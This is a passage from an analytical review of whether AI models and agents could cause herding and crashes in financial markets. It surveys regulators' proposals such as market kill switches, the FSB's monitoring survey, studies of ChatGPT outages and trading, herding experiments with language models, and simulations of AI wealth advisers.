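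The exception seems right, and it covers the same risk that Knot listed. A capital requirement is based on one firm's exposures, while the danger from a common model depends on how many other firms use it. It would be hard to justify making a bank hold more capital because its competitors had bought the same software. The ECB's older test, acting once a problem becomes apparent, has another weakness here, because a shared error may first become apparent in a crash. However, a rule written now would have to target trading that hardly anyone does yet.

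Several proposals concern AI suppliers. The ECB paper called for stronger oversight of critical providers, better data and changes to market safeguards. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers critical IT suppliers only for their cloud services and does not deal with the systemic risks they create. They suggest giving AI providers a financial stake in the outcome, as investors often expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds. This could make providers more careful, but only if the law was clear about who was liable when a model contributed to a loss, and it would not prevent firms from all buying the same model.

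In the United States, part of the debate is whether to keep existing safeguards. Barr (2025) described the Fed's long interest in AI in *AI and Central Banking*, a speech at a financial technology festival in Singapore. On a panel there, he said he worried that the United States would let the pendulum swing too far and lower its guardrails, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

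### Halting the market

One of Breeden's ideas was a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI systems threatened it. Some reports made this sound like a demand. AGCC, for example, wrote that she had "called for" a kill switch. It is better to treat it as an open question, since Seers describes it as one of several measures under consideration and Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank was exploring it.

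A switch for "faulty" agents would not address the concern the FPC raised in November, that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent was working as intended. A switch triggered by large price moves, as ordinary circuit breakers are, would work without anyone having to find a fault or identify which orders came from AI. But it would also stop trading that had nothing to do with AI, including purchases that might have steadied the price.

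Adrian also said that circuit breakers and kill switches have helped to contain stress in highly liquid markets, but may work less well in private or fragmented ones, where he feared fast trading would spread. An exchange can halt its own trading, but no single operator can halt trading in bonds or loans that hundreds of dealers and funds trade with one another.

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities may need to extend existing circuit breakers to more places and use them more often, and could use AI to operate them. The FPC prefers a more gradual approach, in which safeguards develop as firms give agents more authority. That makes sense while autonomy is rare, provided that supervisors can tell when this changes.

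Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, is among the critics who doubt that the authorities are ready. He and Andreas Uthemann argue that regulation alone will not contain the systemic risks from AI. Cecchetti and colleagues agree, and cite the pair on the possibility that central banks may have to make emergency loans to a wider range of institutions, and much faster than before. Authorities might even use AI to manage this lending over intervals too short for people to react.

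Cecchetti and colleagues argue that a supervisor who relies on today's conventional tools to oversee deep-learning systems "will be blind to emerging risks". They want supervisors to develop their own AI infrastructure where possible, and European authorities to share the cost. Buying commercial tools could leave supervisors too dependent on what the industry tells them, as happened with complex derivatives before the crisis of 2007–09. Cecchetti and colleagues also recognise that supervisors who all trust the same few AI tools could repeat the problem they are supposed to detect.

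### How independent the warnings are

A large number of institutions have mentioned AI herding, but many of them draw on the same work. In their policy note, Cecchetti and colleagues highlight five sets of contributions: the FSB's 2024 report, the paper by Aldasoro and his co-authors, several papers by Danielsson and Uthemann, a report by a panel of experts for the G7, and a 2025 book-length study of AI in finance. Gambacorta co-wrote both the Aldasoro paper and the 2025 study. Anton Korinek, another of Aldasoro's co-authors, sat on the G7 panel. Gambacorta presented his summary at the European Systemic Risk Board's conference three months before the board's scientific committee reported.

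The official bodies overlap too. The Bank of England's governor chairs the FSB, and the Bank contributed to the FSB's 12 practices for firms. Breeden and Adrian both made their June remarks at the ECB's forum. These links are legitimate, since international bodies exist partly so that officials can exchange views, and experts on a narrow subject will cite one another. But a hypothesis gains no evidence when five institutions repeat it. Their agreement is stronger evidence on questions where they have their own information, such as how much autonomy British firms give to agents, than on whether common models will make traders sell together.

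Some of the same authorities are now trying to produce new evidence. In June 2026 the BIS (2026) announced Project Logos, in which it works with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe agents built on language models as they manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project aims, among other things, to find out what drives correlated behaviour, whether stress amplifies it, and which interventions might change it. The researchers also plan to compare the agents with simple rule-based ones, which matters because AI agents that trade alike add to the danger only if they are more alike, or faster, than the programs and people they replace.

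## The evidence so far

Nobody appears to have shown that AI-driven herding has deepened a real market fall. The closest evidence is a 2026 study of ChatGPT outages, which found signs that small investors traded more alike when the chatbot was working. Laboratory experiments give mixed results, partly because they test different kinds of similarity. Most simulations show what might happen if AI controlled far more money than it does now.

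### What supervisors can measure

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB how authorities could monitor AI in finance. The FSB surveyed its members and published the results on 10 October in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but few collected any on AI-related correlations. A few asked firms to rank herding and common models against other AI risks, which measures the firms' opinions rather than their trading. Fewer than half collected monitoring data annually, and none did so more often, so they could easily miss herding that lasted only an afternoon.

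The FSB wrote that direct indicators, such as stress test results or a measure of how AI models interact, "are not currently available", and suggested three proxies in the meantime. It found "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, though it thought this could change quickly.

One possible indicator of herding risk is the number of institutions that use each popular pre-trained model, or models with similar features or training data. A high count would mean that many firms could make the same mistake, but it would not show whether they trade on the model's output, which mattered more in Li and Bandyopadhyay's simulation.

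Another measure is the statistical association between AI use in a particular activity and the volatility or correlation of prices. This comes closest to measuring an effect, but the FSB warned that cause is hard to establish. Firms might adopt AI fastest in markets that were already volatile, for instance, or a change in interest rates might move share prices together. The FSB also warned that firms reveal little about their use of AI and that a statistical model may stop fitting when market conditions change.

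The FSB also suggested tracking how much autonomy AI has in important markets, because correlations may be more likely if people don't intervene. However, this wouldn't measure how similar the decisions are. A market in which thousands of people approved the same chatbot's suggestion would score lower than one full of autonomous agents with different strategies.

### Trading data

The IMF examined AI in capital markets in a chapter of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues, 2024), which includes evidence on exchange-traded funds (ETFs). According to the IMF's article on the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), AI-driven ETFs replace their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share ETF takes well over a year. Several AI-driven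 ETFs traded more than usual during the market turmoil of March 2020.

A rise in turnover shows that a fund traded more, but it doesn't show whether the fund sold or made the same trades as other funds. The IMF described these ETFs as small, and March 2020 was more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the episode provides little evidence about language models. The monthly turnover is better evidence for Adrian's concern about speed than for Knot's concern about herding.

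ChatGPT outages offer a better test, because they usually have nothing to do with the market and let researchers compare trading with and without the tool, typically over an hour or two. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) makes this comparison. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 per cent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin work. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news and for those with more short-term institutional shareholders, according to the paper's abstract, much of which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Prices also varied less during outages, and each trade moved them less.

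This is good evidence that people use ChatGPT's answers to trade, which is the third premise of the FSB's argument. It doesn't show herding, because volume would fall by 6 per cent whether the missing traders had all wanted to buy or had split evenly between buying and selling. Cheng and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of less informed trading during outages. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run, but left its risks to future research.

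Another study came closer to measuring the direction of trades by comparing them with "AI sentiment", a signal the researchers extracted with AI. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), small investors' trades began to match this signal almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the match fell away during outages. Traders who follow the same signal tend to trade alike, though if the signal is accurate, this is the efficient, "spurious" kind of herding. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, already followed AI sentiment before ChatGPT existed, so some professionals may have traded on similar machine-made signals for years.

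The most direct test so far is by Xiaoxue He of Lancaster University. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) covers 21 full ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 to 390 minutes. It compares trading in 2,340 shares during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same intervals on the five previous trading days. Small investors made 6.3 per cent fewer trades during outages. A placebo test that moved each outage to the day before found no significant effect, and dropping days with company news or major economic announcements changed the results little.

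Shares also moved together less while ChatGPT was down. The largest common factor explained 11.4 per cent of the variation in returns across the market, against 17.0 per cent at other times. Volatility fell by about 9 per cent, and its market-wide component fell by 27.5 per cent. Liquidity improved, with individual trades moving prices about 15 per cent less. Xiaoxue He suggests that small investors normally help steady prices by trading against recent moves, and do this less when they have ChatGPT.

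The herding hypothesis predicts all of this, but the evidence on what investors bought and sold is weaker. If ChatGPT led people to trade in the same direction, the gap between their buying and selling should have been wider when it was available, but Xiaoxue He found no significant change in its size. The balance of buying and selling was steadier with ChatGPT available, which the study treats as a sign of more similar decisions. If it was steady because everyone was selling all afternoon, the gap should have widened too. The claim that small investors were overreacting together is also tentative. Prices reversed after they sold, and the reversal seemed weaker during outages, but none of the seven main estimates of that difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

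The results also call for caution because the market-wide estimates depend on just 21 outages, although the sample has nearly 1.6 million observations. Losing 6 per cent of small investors' trades would be unlikely to reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter on its own. Professionals may have lost access to ChatGPT as well. Xiaoxue He acknowledges having no record of individual accounts or of what users asked ChatGPT, and notes that some users may have switched to other chatbots, which would make the estimates too low. The study suggests that a popular chatbot can make ordinary trading somewhat more uniform, but it did not test a crash and provides little evidence about forced selling by banks and funds.

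Some market evidence suggests the opposite. Xiaoxue He cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues, who found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT increased the correlation between investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile. This seems to mean that each person's portfolio became less diversified, not that different people's portfolios became more alike. ChatGPT could plausibly help each investor diversify while making different investors' portfolios more similar.

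### Do AI models follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tests for herding in the strict sense. It repeats a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing their 32 financial professionals with 32 AI agents running on four language models. Traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and states what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal, and is herding if most earlier traders also bought.

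In a second version, there is only a 15 per cent chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value. Traders with a signal know that something has, but the dealer who sets the price doesn't, so the price reacts too slowly to their trades. Following the crowd can then be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026) gave these results in conference slides:

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version: followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% |
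| Basic version: traded the same way whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| Second version: followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Second version: traded the same way whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% |

When the AI agents ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd, but their reasoning was sometimes wrong. In one case the price had reached 62 after four purchases, one sale and a round without a trade. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. It had left out the earlier purchases. Including them raised the correct estimate to 83 even after a bad signal, so it should have bought.

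Hansen and Lee then gave the agents guidance on maximising profit, to mimic the tuning that a financial firm would probably do. The agents herded in 47 per cent of their decisions, and their average expected profit in the second version rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A firm would therefore have good reason to train away the independence that makes the first result reassuring. The agents' judgment was also fragile. They followed their signals 98.5 per cent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 50.8 per cent of the time when the colours were swapped.

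The experiment has little bearing on correlation between traders that use the same model. Each trader had a separate signal, so agents that ignored the crowd were bound to differ. In a real market, copies of one model may all receive the same announcement. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that their definition is narrower than the FSB's. The models they tested, which also included Claude 3.5, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, are now old.

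Newer models may be more easily influenced by other traders. In asset-market experiments, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of behaviour among language models. The frontier models traded on an asset's underlying value in some settings but switched to following price trends when they met trend-following traders. This is closer to procyclicality than to strict herding, and it means that a model tested alone may behave differently among other traders. No experiment has tested whether AI agents copy one another more in a crisis, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out. That gap matters because the FSB is mainly concerned about markets under stress.

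Models also seem to defer to experts. *Fin-Bias* (2026) compared language models' investment ratings with those of human analysts. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude generally agreed with the analyst about 85 to 90 per cent of the time, or slightly more, without seeing the analyst's rating. When the researchers included the rating, agreement rose sharply across the models, with many averaging above 90 per cent. Only the increase is evidence of copying, because the initial agreement could have come from models and analysts drawing the same conclusion from the same facts.

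### Do different models choose the same investments?

Ross and colleagues' test of seven models is the main evidence that they do. Its 64 scenarios varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views, and the researchers averaged five answers from each model to reduce chance variation. A pair's average capability and whether its models shared a developer together accounted for 48 or 58 per cent of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the benchmark. This relationship is strong, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the result is probably less certain than the study's statistics suggest. The researchers also did not compare the models with human traders, and people who read the same news also agree with one another.

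*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave GPT, Gemini and Llama an investor questionnaire 100 times each. The models' stated risk tolerance differed significantly, and GPT and Llama differed on every question about it. But 293 of the 300 responses gave an investment horizon of more than five years. Differences in risk tolerance might lead the models to recommend different amounts of shares and bonds, though a questionnaire can't show whether they would sell at different times.

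A single model may also give different clients much the same advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) measured the overlap between the portfolios that each of four models recommended to different clients. Web search made individual portfolios better diversified for all four models, but it made clients' portfolios more alike for three. GPT-4o tailored its advice most, and the newer GPT-5.4 models tailored theirs less. This fits the reading of the Italian ban above, in which AI improves each investor's diversification but reduces the variety among investors. The FSB hopes that AI will produce more customised strategies, but access to more information did not have that effect here.

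These tests establish the second premise, that similar models give similar answers, more firmly than the other premises. However, they cover only recommendations and hypothetical trades, and a professional fund would normally add its own data, limits and instructions.

### Simulated markets

Simulations can cover every step of the argument, from a model's decision to a fall in prices, but only by assuming much of what happens in between. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports simulations using reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. According to Hansen and Lee, the trading programs learned to coordinate and earned more than they could have under competition. This supports the remark about collusion in Knot's speech, not the argument about correlations, and the programs were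 not language models.

In their simulated market, Ross and colleagues also checked whether the AI agents' orders pushed the price towards fair value. With neutral comments, every order did. With the false comments about fair value, the proportion fell to 68 per cent for Google's Gemini model, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the comments told the agents to use a lower valuation, so the test partly measured obedience. The agents also started with identical portfolios and ran out of cash or shares at similar moments. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main source of the behaviour that different model families shared. Real funds would be less alike in these respects.

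Kohli's October 2026 simulation of AI wealth advisers, the most detailed of the group, uses 33 years of returns on 20 large American shares. Its main measure is the size of the five-day fall that the advisers alone cause only 1 per cent of the time. This was 0.62 per cent when the advisers managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

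Concentration among AI providers did not increase these falls. When advisers placed large bets on their opinions, the figure was 2.05 per cent if their views were independent and 1.44 per cent if they all used one provider. The imbalances that shared opinions created between shares absorbed some of the later market-wide selling. This apparent benefit depends on Kohli's assumption that each extra order moves a price less than the one before, and it largely disappeared when he made price changes proportional to orders.

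Kohli concludes that concentration instead causes crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares at once. His evidence for this is less clear. Larger bets increased the distortion of individual share prices relative to the market from 3.27 to 4.45 per cent on his measure of extreme moves, while market-wide selling hardly changed. But replacing today's concentration with ten equal providers reduced the distortion by only 1 per cent with small bets and 5 per cent with large ones. More tailored advice reduced it by 10 and 15 per cent respectively. The crowding seems to come mainly from agreement across all the models, which adding providers doesn't remove.

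Concentration mattered when a false signal reached only one provider. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider served 80 per cent of clients, compared with 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 per cent, however many providers there were.

Kohli tested several remedies for market-wide selling, with advisers managing 5 per cent of the market:

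| Remedy | Change in extreme market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Much more tailored advice | +6% |
| Large random changes to each adviser's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% |
| A limit on advisers' daily trading | −27% to −59%, depending on how strict it was |
| Slower trades, different rules and a medium limit together | −63% |

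The random changes also cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3 percentage points of return a year, because they caused far too much trading. The combined remedy had no measurable cost. Its trading limit took effect on only 0.7 per cent of days, compared with more than half for the strictest limit used alone.

The best remedy for extreme selling depended on the rule that made clients sell. Where advisers cut holdings when volatility rose, giving clients different rules reduced extreme selling by 65 per cent, and slower trading reduced it by 19 per cent. Where advisers sold after losses, slower trading reduced extreme selling by 34 per cent, and different rules had no clear effect.

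Kohli also replayed past crises with the advisers managing 10 per cent of the market. The 2020 crash was a fall of 39.7 per cent in his sample, and the advisers deepened it by about 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point, which was about 1.5 percentage points higher than without them. Fast advisers therefore seem most dangerous in sudden crashes.

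Two of the FSB's proxies would have worked poorly in this simulated world. Across 240 versions of the economy, concentration among providers was useless for predicting later market-wide selling, whereas an index combining the advisers' total orders with volatility and price impact explained 56 per cent of the variation. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5 to 19.7 per cent a year when advisers managed 15 per cent of the market, so a supervisor looking for a link between AI adoption and average volatility could easily have missed the danger.

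How far these results apply to real markets depends on the simulation's assumptions. Kohli's simulated advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. He assumes that half of them sell when volatility rises and 30 per cent cut their holdings after a loss, so it is not surprising that automatic rules, rather than opinions, drive market-wide selling. The simulation leaves out bonds and has no independent investors who might anticipate the selling and either buy or sell first. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62 per cent of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but asking a chatbot about a share is very different from letting it trade, and Barr judges that firms do not yet widely let AI trade. Kohli notes that there is not yet large-scale data on the orders agents actually place.
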